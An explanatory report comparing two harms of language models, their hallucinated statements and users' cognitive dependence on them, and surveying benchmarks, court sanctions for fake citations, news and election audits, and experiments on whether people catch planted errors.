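# Hallucination or Dependence: Which Harm from Language Models Deserves the Most Attention?

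## What are the two harms, and what does each side claim?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a request. People use products built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to look things up, draft letters, write code and get advice. Arguments about how this affects society often focus on two harms. The models sometimes state falsehoods in the same confident prose as everything else they write, and the people who use them may stop checking, stop practising and gradually lose the ability to judge for themselves. Some writers treat the false statements as the central problem, while others think the weakened judgement is more fundamental and would remain even if the models stopped making mistakes.

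The two harms often occur together, which is partly why the argument is hard to settle. In December 2025 Rudy Renfer, an assistant US attorney with a thirty-year career, was defending the Department of Defense in a lawsuit brought by Derence Fivehouse. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Lawyer Quits Before Judicial Scolding for AI Brief Error*, Fivehouse is a retired Air Force colonel and lawyer, representing himself in a challenge to limits on coverage of weight-loss drugs. Renfer drafted a brief with an AI tool and filed it without verifying the quotations. Fivehouse looked them up. The judge's order in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, lists quotations that appear nowhere in the decisions Renfer named, rulings that the appeals court never made, and a reference to page 296 of an opinion that ends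 on page 295. Renfer at first blamed a clerical error, and admitted using AI only when the judge went through the false passages with him.

The judge held Renfer responsible because anyone could by then foresee that such a tool might invent authorities. Renfer had already lost his job, and the judge also reprimanded him publicly. The brief's legal arguments were valid even though the authorities cited for them were invented, so the damage was the time that Fivehouse and the court spent exposing the inventions, and some loss of confidence in the courts. The judge worried more about cases in which nobody notices, since some judges lack the time to verify every citation and some clients cannot pay a lawyer to do it. Nothing in the order suggests that Renfer had forgotten how to look up a case. He could have checked and did not. Much of the dispute over hallucination and dependence is about the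 difference between a person who does not check and a person who no longer can.

### Why fluent text can be false

Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text to predict the next fragment, a word or part of one. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next fragment, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. People then rate the model's answers, and the developers train the model further to give answers like those rated highly. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, point out that this can make the model more likely to give assertive answers and answers that match what people already believe.

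The likeliest continuation is often true because reliable information is common in the training text, and developers can also train for accuracy. But accuracy is only one of several training targets, so Wachter and her co-authors, all at the Oxford Internet Institute, call the models "incidental truth tellers." A legal citation, for example, has a fixed form, with party names, a volume, a page and a year. A model trained on a great many citations can fill in that form convincingly whether or not the case exists. Readers have learned to treat detail and fluency as signs of knowledge, because a person usually needs some knowledge to produce that kind of detail, but this inference fails when a model produces the text.

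Letting the model search the web first helps, but early products could still invent facts. In December 2023, Wachter and colleagues asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot why the former British prime minister Boris Johnson had been indicted. He never had been, but the chatbot invented a scandal and linked it to a real newspaper article about Johnson's and Donald Trump's troubles.

A *hallucination* is a plausible but false or invented statement produced by a language model. Whether it does harm depends on who notices it. The *catch rate* is the share of a model's errors that someone or something detects before they do harm. An *uncaught error* is one that passes every check and that somebody then believes or acts on. Fivehouse caught Renfer's errors. In a California appeal, 21 of the 23 case quotations in a brief were fake, and opposing counsel missed them but the court found them, according to the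 law blog WisBlawg (2025).

Suppose a model gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and its users catch 6 of those errors, leaving 4 uncaught. Halving the number of wrong answers, with the catch rate unchanged, would reduce the uncaught errors to 2. So would catching 8 of the 10 instead of 6. Much of the disagreement is about which of these two approaches people are neglecting.

### Three meanings of dependence

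*Dependence* means relying on a model in a way that leaves a person less willing or able to judge or act without it. Writers use the word for at least three things: not checking a model's answers, losing a skill, and relying on a chatbot for emotional support.

Researchers have the most terms for failure to check a model's output. *Overreliance* is relying on a model more than its accuracy on the task justifies. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that it is something people do, as distinct from the trust they feel. A programmer who accepts code with a security hole has overrelied, even if wary of the tool. *Automation bias*, a term used in research on cockpits and clinics, is the tendency to accept an automated system's output despite available evidence against it. *Cognitive surrender*, a term from the researchers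 Shaw and Nave, is adopting a model's answer with minimal scrutiny. These terms overlap but differ in meaning. Someone who copies out an answer unread has surrendered in Shaw and Nave's sense, but has overrelied only if the model is too unreliable on that kind of question to justify copying it.

*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill through disuse, or the failure to acquire one because a machine does the work. It can be detected by measuring *unaided performance*, which is how well a person does a task once the model is no longer there. Deskilling can result from *cognitive offloading*, which means handing a mental task to an outside aid. Offloading can also be harmless, as when people write shopping lists. AIhub's *It's tempting to offload your thinking to AI* (2026) likewise says that the trouble may lie in how people use AI rather than in offloading itself.

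One ability at stake is *suspension of judgement*, which means declining to answer because one does not know enough. It is easy to overlook because it produces nothing visible. Wachter and colleagues observed in 2024 that general-purpose models answered readily on almost any topic and rarely indicated how confident they were. Someone who always has such a model available may get little practice in suspending judgement.

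*Emotional reliance* is turning to a model for comfort or company in a way that displaces other people. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish it from reliance on a model for tasks. The dispute over hallucination and dependence concerns only cognitive dependence, which is failing to check a model's output and losing skills by relying on it. In this report, "dependence" without a qualifier means cognitive dependence.

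### The dependence thesis, weak and strong

The weak form of the thesis is that errors matter mainly because people do not check the answers they get. Stein gives a simple example in *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, a 2026 essay whose byline also credits ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM. An office worker asks an AI assistant whether a contract clause is enforceable, skims the confident reply and sends an email based on it.

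Stein argues that people who use a system that is right most of the time learn that checking wastes effort, so they check less and are less likely to notice when the system fails. If so, a more reliable model can make the problem worse, an effect Stein calls "learned carelessness", a phrase from automation research. Experts have some protection, because a physician, for example, can usually see when a recommendation makes no clinical sense. Many ordinary users have none, because they may not know what a good answer would look like or may get no sign that anything has gone wrong. Stein admits that skipping the check is often reasonable, since verifying an answer can take longer than generating it.

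This is still an argument about errors, because the careless email does no harm if the assistant is right about the contract clause. But in one of Stein's examples, a hiring manager lets a model summarise and rank the applicants, reads fewer applications, and "becomes less certain what a strong candidate actually looks like". That would be a loss even if every ranking were correct. The example illustrates the strong form of the thesis, that judgement would decay even if models were always right, but it is hypothetical and Stein offers no data for it.

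Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, also fears that people may lose the ability to think for themselves, Jackson (2026) reports in *Some AI risks more subtle than others*. Jackson counters that people freed from tedious work by machines may turn to better problems, as Charles Darwin and other gentlemen of leisure once did. Eric So, a professor at MIT, argues in the book *The Collision* that chatbots can cause "cognitive atrophy", according to MIT News' *Are we outsourcing our thinking to AI*. An engineer at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave the warning that TechRadar used as a headline, *'Skills you stop exercising are going to go away'*.

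Ibrahim and colleagues go beyond warnings to a list of risks, which they sort by who bears them and how soon.

| Who bears the risk | Near term | Long term |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | High-stakes errors, such as a wrong diagnosis, a brief with invented cases or insecure code | Loss of skill, and of the motivation to solve problems alone; emotional overdependence |
| Institutions and society | Weak oversight, and failures that spread because many organisations use the same system | Ideas, phrasing and social norms that grow more alike |

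Most of the harms in the near-term column occur only when a model is wrong. The strong thesis gets its support from the long-term column, where very few harms depend on the model being wrong.

Ibrahim and colleagues accept the obvious objection that calculators made people slower at mental arithmetic without doing great harm, but they see two differences. Calculators are highly reliable, while language models are not yet reliable across everything people ask of them. Critical thinking is also a broader skill than arithmetic, because people use it to evaluate every kind of information, with or without a model. The difference in reliability would disappear as models improved, so the strong thesis has to rest on the difference in breadth.

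The case for dependence can also draw on questions that have no correct answer. Ibrahim and colleagues mention life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgements, where greater accuracy cannot help because there is no benchmark to be accurate against. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), a preprint on human judgement and AI, adds a mechanism in which users ask leading questions, stop when they get an answer they like, and then treat that answer as independent confirmation. The deeper risk it describes is that people hand over responsibility for what they believe. A notice that the model "may make mistakes" formally leaves that responsibility with the user but changes little in practice.

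Ibrahim and colleagues concede that the evidence of harm is thin and often consists of isolated cases, which they attribute partly to a lack of good measures. That lack might explain why evidence is missing, but it isn't evidence of harm. They also had three language models classify 1,339 entries in a public database of AI incidents, and found that reports of overreliance rose as AI spread. But the database records things that visibly went wrong, so a skill that fades over several years would probably never appear in it.

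### The error thesis

People who put errors first have a practical advantage because they can document false statements. A court can compare an invented quotation with the real opinion. In November 2026, Ohio's supreme court suspended a lawyer partly over four invented cases, as Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports. Nobody can similarly document someone's failure to form a judgement.

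Errors also hurt people who never chose to use a model. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) discusses Robby Starbuck's lawsuit, which alleges that Meta's Llama model falsely described him as a participant in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. However careful he was, Starbuck could not have stopped a model from giving that answer to other people. The weak dependence thesis is of little help in his case, since he can only hope that those people check the answer.

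The theory behind this position comes largely from Wachter and colleagues, who call the problem *careless speech*. They define it as text that answers a factual question authoritatively and has at least one of seven defects. The defects include outright invention, missing context, reliance on a single school of thought, missing signals of uncertainty, and summaries that misreport their sources. The concept is therefore wider than hallucination. Wachter and colleagues consider subtle inaccuracies that only an expert would spot a greater danger to knowledge than obvious hallucinations.

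Hallucinations harm the people they misinform, and the errors can also build up in public sources. Wachter and colleagues describe how a US teenager who spoke no Scots wrote much of the Scots-language Wikipedia by swapping in words from a dictionary. Few readers looked closely, and ChatGPT, when asked to answer in Scots, later produced what amounted to accented English. They expect models' own errors to spread the same way, into public sources and then into the next generation of models. In software, models sometimes invent the same non-existent code package repeatedly, and an attacker can publish malicious code under that name. That code can then reach programmers who have never used a language model.

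Wachter and colleagues blame providers for the errors, which they describe as "an effect of design choices taken by LLM providers". They say companies encourage users to trust the product and then disclaim its accuracy in notices that are easy to miss. They found few duties of truthfulness in European law that would bind these companies, and proposed a new one. In the University of Oxford's *Large language models pose risk to society and need tighter regulation* (2024), Wachter complained that current incentives reduce developers' liability and raise profit instead of making the technology more truthful.

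Later writers also emphasize responsibility but disagree about the remedy. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) cites the work on careless speech and concludes, from examples of harmful output in general, that the provider must bear some legal responsibility. *Law Proofing the Future* treats careless machine design like a human slip, but holds that existing defamation law covers it and that no new rights or regulations are necessary.

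The judge in the Fivehouse case, by contrast, blamed the user. The two views can be reconciled. Renfer had a professional duty to verify the brief and the means to do so, while Starbuck had neither. It seems fair to hold users responsible when they could have caught the error, and the maker responsible when no user could have.

The two sides overlap. Wachter and colleagues also complain that models help people outsource critical thinking. Walsh, who worries about lost independence of mind, is just as angry at the models' makers. In Information Age's *AI expert Toby Walsh slams govt for not regulating harms*, Walsh hopes the parents suing OpenAI over their teenage son's death will win.

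### What it takes to deserve the most attention

Which harm deserves the most attention depends on more than how bad each one is, because further research or a new law might do more good elsewhere. Five tests help decide between them.

- Size: how many people does the harm affect, and how badly?
- Likelihood: how probable is it, or how sure is anyone that it is already happening?
- Reversibility: can people undo it afterwards?
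- Response to effort: would work on the problem reduce it?
- Existing effort: how much work does it already get? Where thousands of people are busy with a problem, one more may add little.

Those who think errors deserve the most attention argue that they demonstrably occur and that an identifiable group of companies could reduce them. Those more concerned about dependence argue that its harm is large and hard to reverse, and that too little is being done about it. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that human capabilities may diminish irreversibly. Stein objects that public debate dwells on the models' faults and overlooks the users. Ken Purnell, an educational neuroscientist interviewed by Roberts (2026) in *The real AI risk isn’t what you think*, says that governments and companies working on safeguards are addressing only half the problem.

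The split is not perfect, because Wachter and colleagues also argue from size and reversibility when they write about the slow degradation of shared knowledge, and they admit that such harms are hard to measure. For these harms, the error thesis is no better documented than the strong dependence thesis. It has stronger evidence only for discrete errors with known victims.

Errors may be the more certain harm and lost judgement the harder one to repair, so each side could be right on the test it prefers. Ranking the harms requires measuring both on the same tests, then deciding how much weight to give a well-documented, correctable harm against an uncertain one that might be permanent.

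## How often are models wrong, and what damage have their errors done?

No single figure describes how often models are wrong, because the rate depends heavily on the task and on what the tester counts.

A model's error rate depends on whether one counts claims or answers. According to Aigazine, about 0.8% of the claims made by GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, were wrong, but 5.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. The rate per answer is higher because one answer makes many claims. If each claim has a 0.8% chance of being wrong and the mistakes are independent, an answer with seven claims has about a 5.5% chance (1 − 0.992⁷) of containing a mistake, and one with twenty claims has about a 15% chance. Although the rate per claim looks better in an announcement, someone who acts on a whole answer needs the rate per answer.

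### Answers from memory

In a *closed-book* test, the model has no documents or web search and must answer from what it learned in training. It usually recalls facts that appear thousands of times in the training text, but often fails to recall those that appear only once or twice. When it can't recall a fact, it either guesses or declines to answer, so a good test counts wrong answers and declined questions separately.

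Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their makers, publishes three results from AA-Omniscience, its set of difficult factual questions. *Accuracy* is the share of questions the model gets right. The *net score* is the share it gets right minus the share it gets wrong, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers it. The *hallucination rate* is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, which include those it declined to answer.

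Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first answers the other 40 wrongly, while the second declines to answer 38 of them and gets two wrong. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but the first has a hallucination rate of 100% and a net score of 20, while the second has a hallucination rate of 5% and a net score of 58.

Among the newest models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, so it gets at most 21% of these questions wrong. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates of this group, at 4%. A user might prefer Fable if they can check the answers and Gemini if they cannot. However, a low hallucination rate does not imply high accuracy. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a very small model that presumably declined nearly every question it could not answer.

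Scores on this test have risen quickly. In late 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and the leader, Gemini 3 Pro, had 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In Artificial Analysis's results, the best score was 33 in April 2026 and 44 in September, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led.

Subtracting a model's net score from its accuracy gives the share of questions it got wrong. That share was 37% for GPT-5.5 in April (57 minus 20) and 24% for Claude Fable 5.1 in September (67 minus 43). GPT-5.5 declined to answer only about 6 questions in 100, and Fable 5.1 about 9. Most of the improvement therefore came from more correct answers, and when either model lacked the right answer, it still usually gave a wrong one instead of declining. Artificial Analysis has since revised the test, so Fable 5.2's 79% is not strictly comparable to the earlier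 scores.

Developers also publish their own results in system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, reviews the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On an internal set of hard questions, 60.1% of the model's answers were right and 12.9% were unsure, which leaves 27% wrong. For Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, Anthropic reported 11% higher accuracy than its predecessor and a 6% higher hallucination rate, according to the marketing site Elite Content Marketer. Both can rise together, since a model can answer more questions correctly and also decline less often when it lacks the answer.

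Developers' figures are often hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's best score at any effort setting. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told the magazine that the model's system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests, including the one for hallucination. Relative improvements are even harder to interpret. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant makes 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than an earlier model on medical, legal and financial questions. That could mean a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%.

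### Answers from documents and the web

Models hallucinate less when they can look facts up instead of relying on memory. OpenAI put GPT-5.2's average hallucination rate at 10.9%, and *GPT‑5.2* (stephenvantran, 2025) notes that the rate was lower when the model could browse the web. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, errors also fell more on questions that allowed search (55%) than on questions answered from memory (35%), according to Google DeepMind (2025).

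A model given a document can still misread it or add something it does not contain, and a web search can turn up a page that is itself wrong. Several tests measure these failures. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) presents Google's set of factual tests, including one on supplied documents and one on images. CodingFleet collects results from Vectara, a company that has models summarise documents and looks for statements the documents do not support. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a study of legal research tools that look up real law before they answer. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don't Check Out* (2026) describes an audit of Perplexity, a search product that attaches citations to its claims.

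| Task | Test and date | Model or product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from a supplied document | FACTS Grounding, December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 69% accurate |
| Answer a question about an image | FACTS Multimodal, December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 46% accurate |
| Summarise a document | Vectara, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 9.3% hallucination rate |
| Summarise a document | Vectara, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% hallucination rate |
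| Answer legal research questions | Magesh and colleagues, 2025 | Leading legal research tools | Hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time |
| Cite a web page for a factual claim | Haus Research, September 2026 | Perplexity | 34.7% of citations failed |

The tests use different questions and marking schemes, so the results cannot be used to rank the tasks by difficulty. Most of the models are also at least several months old. Still, giving a model a source clearly does not guarantee an accurate answer. Long documents are a particular problem, because the relevant passage may sit among many similar ones and a long answer contains more claims that may be wrong. CodingFleet also found that reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem before answering, made hallucination two to three times as common. Reasoning may lead a model to add inferences that a faithful summary should leave out.

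In the Perplexity audit, Haus Research checked 1,826 citations behind claims about 210 technology companies. It failed a citation if the page would not open or contained none of the figures that Perplexity attributed to it. The claim might still have been true, but a reader could not have confirmed it by following the link. Another audit found that a network of 215,128 machine-made "best software" pages had become the third-largest source behind Perplexity's product recommendations, and a model can mislead users even when it reports such pages accurately.

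### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 544 prompts that are easy for people. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the prompts come in 136 groups of four, each with an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout. Most other tests use difficult questions and give the model one chance at each.

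The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so they could do every task. But they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and closely related variants. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. One lower-ranked model's score fell by 80 percentage points when it had to be right consistently rather than just once.

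Some of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time will get four questions in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴), even if nothing about the questions confuses it. Either way, a person who tries a question once, gets a correct answer and concludes that the model can handle that kind of task will sometimes be mistaken.

The exam overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd. Problems with visual perception also caused 73% of the wrong answers. An error such as miscounting mugs isn't much like inventing a court case, so the exam provides little evidence of how often models invent things.

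### News and elections

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a test of how chatbots answer questions about the news. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The most common fault was poor sourcing, which was a serious problem in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated facts, appeared in 20%. That 20% is closer to a rate of false answers than the 45% most headlines used.

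In 2026, Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. The 90% figure needs care because judgements about bias and sources leave more room for dispute. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI's chief executive, Campbell Brown, wanted the study to hold the model makers more accountable, and that Anthropic responded by asking to review the underlying data.

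Answers about voting logistics are easier to mark because a registration deadline is either right or wrong. Dewey Square Group, a consulting firm, tested seven chatbots on such questions for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, and the American radio network NPR covered the results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). In October 2026, 13.9% of the answers were wrong or outdated. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that 5.9% of answers had errors that could mislead a voter into, for example, missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

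A voter's risk of getting a wrong or outdated answer depended mostly on which chatbot they used. Claude gave such answers one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic objected that the researchers had partly tested Claude through its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit said it had compared the two ways of accessing Claude and got similar results. A separate study by the States United Democracy Center, *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings*, found that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to authoritative election information less than half the time.

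All of these figures count faulty answers. None of the researchers identified a voter who missed an election because of one.

### Damage in court

The best-documented damage comes from invented citations in court filings, because opponents have a reason to look up each case and judges put their findings in writing. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about such errors. It contained 2,334 decisions in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on AI-generated falsehoods, with a few exceptions for unconfirmed allegations. One decision can cover dozens of false citations, and many decisions involve no injury beyond wasted time.

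Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction, such as a suspension or a referral to the bar. People without lawyers usually got a warning. Monetary amounts, which include opponents' legal fees as well as fines, appeared in 158 entries. The median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*.

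In April 2026 an Iowa appeals court treated a self-represented person's arguments as waived because no valid legal authority supported them. Given that most Americans cannot afford a lawyer, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford who has analysed Charlotin's data, blames the tools: "it is a scandal that so many have been betrayed by them" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Experts can miss these errors too. freeCodeCamp reports that in April 2026 the law firm S&C, which advises OpenAI, filed an urgent brief with more than 40 fake citations and had to apologize to the judge by letter after its opponents noticed. A senior prosecutor in England cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. According to *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the Guardian understood that the precedent came from an AI answer that appeared during an ordinary internet search.

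An error does more damage when it gets past the lawyers and into a ruling. In a Georgia criminal case, Charlotin's database attributes false authorities to both the prosecutor and the judge. In May 2026 the state's supreme court vacated the trial court's order, sent the case back and imposed a six-month ban on appearing before it. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because the arbitrator had relied on authorities that did not exist. Correcting these decisions put the parties through a second round of litigation.

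Charlotin, who has probably read more of these decisions than anyone, does not think they amount to a major problem. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. That seems a fair judgement of the recorded cases, most of which ended in a warning or a modest fine.

### Damage to patients and reputations

Mistakes in medical advice could do much worse damage, but the evidence is thinner. In 2025 physicians at the University of Washington described a 60-year-old man who had replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. He developed bromide poisoning, became paranoid and spent three weeks in hospital. The physicians never saw the conversation, so they could not know exactly what the chatbot had told him. Their report, in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, covers a single case, so it cannot show how common such injuries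 are.

Other medical evidence is about errors rather than injuries. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) reports that even the most advanced models frequently cite the wrong medical papers, but a wrong reference harms a patient only if somebody bases treatment on it. Injuries would be hard to count, because a patient may not mention the chatbot to a doctor and the illness may have other causes. The shortage of documented injuries is therefore weak evidence that injuries are rare.

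Defamation cases, like Robby Starbuck's against Meta, have an identifiable victim, but it can be difficult to prove that anyone believed the falsehood. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that he had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the story and Walters could show no damage. In a suit against Google, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, alleges that customers cancelled contracts because AI search summaries falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. A count of such lawsuits would include unproven allegations and omit people who never learn what a chatbot says about them.

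### Damage to reports and scientific papers

Errors in professional reports mostly waste the client's money and damage the firm's reputation. In October 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a $440,000 report to the Australian government. The report contained several errors, and the firm admitted using generative AI to help produce it, as Willison noted at the time. KPMG, another large consultancy, published a report on AI that was full of hallucinations, according to *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, 2026). These are single incidents, and they came to light because people outside the firms read the reports closely. Many consultancy reports are seen only by the client, so outsiders can't check them for errors.

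Scientific papers are easier to audit because their references are public. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large repositories. References to works that do not exist rose sharply after language models came into wide use. By a conservative estimate, there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. That is about one for every 750 references in the whole collection, which includes earlier years, so the share among papers from 2025 must be higher.

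The false references were spread thinly across many papers and were more common among small teams and early-career researchers. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Yin also found that the invented references disproportionately credited men and scholars who were already prominent. The direct harm to any one reader is small, perhaps a few minutes spent looking for a paper that does not exist. The larger worry is that false references accumulate in the scientific record.

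Yin's audit counts errors, as the benchmarks do, but these are errors that people published. It is also the only large count here that does not depend on somebody complaining. It found more than 60 times as many false citations in a single year as there are decisions in Charlotin's database. Citations and decisions are different units, and papers contain far more references than briefs do, but the gap still suggests that a record of complaints can miss many errors.

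### Are errors becoming rarer?

Charlotin's recent figures are encouraging. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline. Meanwhile, lawyers have been using AI more. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If lawyers are using AI more but producing fewer fake citations, the rate per filing must be falling.

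Part of the decline may reflect delays in adding cases to the database, however. The database grew by 551 entries between late June and 10 October, from 1,633 to 2,184, but Charlotin dates only 376 cases to the third quarter. He must have been adding many older decisions, so the totals for recent quarters will probably rise too. The yearly total is also still increasing. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that the database contained 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year. The quarterly figures for 2026 already add up to 1,390.

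A fall could also have other causes. Lawyers may check more carefully after seeing colleagues fined, or judges may have stopped writing at length about a familiar problem, in which case Charlotin would not list the decision. Errors may also be getting harder to spot. Hicks points to research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments or relied on rulings that courts had set aside. The cases they cited were real, so a citation checker would have found nothing wrong. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who attributed invented quotations to real cases. When challenged, he removed the quotation marks but kept his inaccurate account of the cases.

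Newer models have not always invented fewer citations. Researchers at Princeton gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations (Princeton CITP, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*). Invented citations became much less common between GPT-3.5 and early versions of GPT-4o, but GPT-5.1 did worse, inventing 6.57% of its citations. At that rate, if errors are independent, a document with ten citations has about an even chance of containing at least one fake. Newer models also produced more citations per document, so there was more to check. The rise in closed-book scores since GPT-5.1's release in late 2025 suggests that its successors probably do better.

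Results on news questions have also fluctuated. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, measures how often chatbots repeat false claims about the news. Elite Content Marketer reports that NewsGuard found rates of 18% in August 2024, 35% in August 2025 and about 29% in January 2026. NewsGuard linked the increase from 2024 to 2025 to chatbots no longer declining to answer.

Error rates could fall steadily without reducing the total number of errors, because people are asking more questions. Claude Fable 5.1 got about a third fewer closed-book questions wrong in September 2026 than GPT-5.5 had in April. If people asked 54% more such questions, the total number of wrong answers would be the same.

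Incident counts can be too high or too low. Some include cases that do not belong. In December 2026 Nebraska's supreme court found two fictitious citations in a brief whose author denied using generative AI, and the court did not determine where they came from. A tracker of AI failures listed the case anyway, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026). *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counts both suspected and confirmed cases in its total of 100. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026, but its definition covers any undisclosed AI use or other problem with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). In one of them, a police officer had Microsoft's Copilot write a "tear-jerking" victim statement, which was serious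 misconduct, but Copilot produced what he had asked for.

The bigger fault in the record of incidents is probably that it misses cases. In court, opposing lawyers look for mistakes in each other's arguments, but most chatbot users have no one checking what they read. Nobody knows how many wrong answers about a tax rule or a drug dose went unnoticed, so the recorded incidents give only a minimum for the harm from errors. They are also a poor basis for comparing errors with dependence, which rarely causes a distinct incident that can be recorded.

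## Do people check what a model tells them?

The harm from errors depends heavily on how many of them users catch. Researchers cannot get that number from incident records, but they can measure it by planting errors and counting how many people accept them.

### Puzzles with planted errors

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10. Such puzzles require no special knowledge, and anyone can check an answer with simple arithmetic.

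The two researchers, both at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, ran three experiments with 1,372 people, who each got seven puzzles and made 9,593 attempts in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Participants with AI access saw a chatbot beside each puzzle and could consult or ignore it. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

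In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the chatbot and solved 45.8% of the puzzles. The other 238 could use it, and they solved 71.0% of the puzzles when it was instructed to be right and 31.5% when it was instructed to be wrong. Access to the chatbot therefore raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 14 when it was wrong (the paper's abstract gives 15). Participants opened the chatbot for slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they opened it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time, so they caught about one error in five.

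The 79.8% overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and many would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway. The fall in accuracy is a better measure. If the chatbot affected answers only when people opened it, the 14.3-point fall across all the puzzles means a fall of about 27 points on the puzzles for which they did (14.3 ÷ 0.528). On balance, then, roughly one consultation in four turned a right answer into a wrong one, which is still a large effect for puzzles that people could have checked in their heads.

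People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at an average of 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for people without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Those who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

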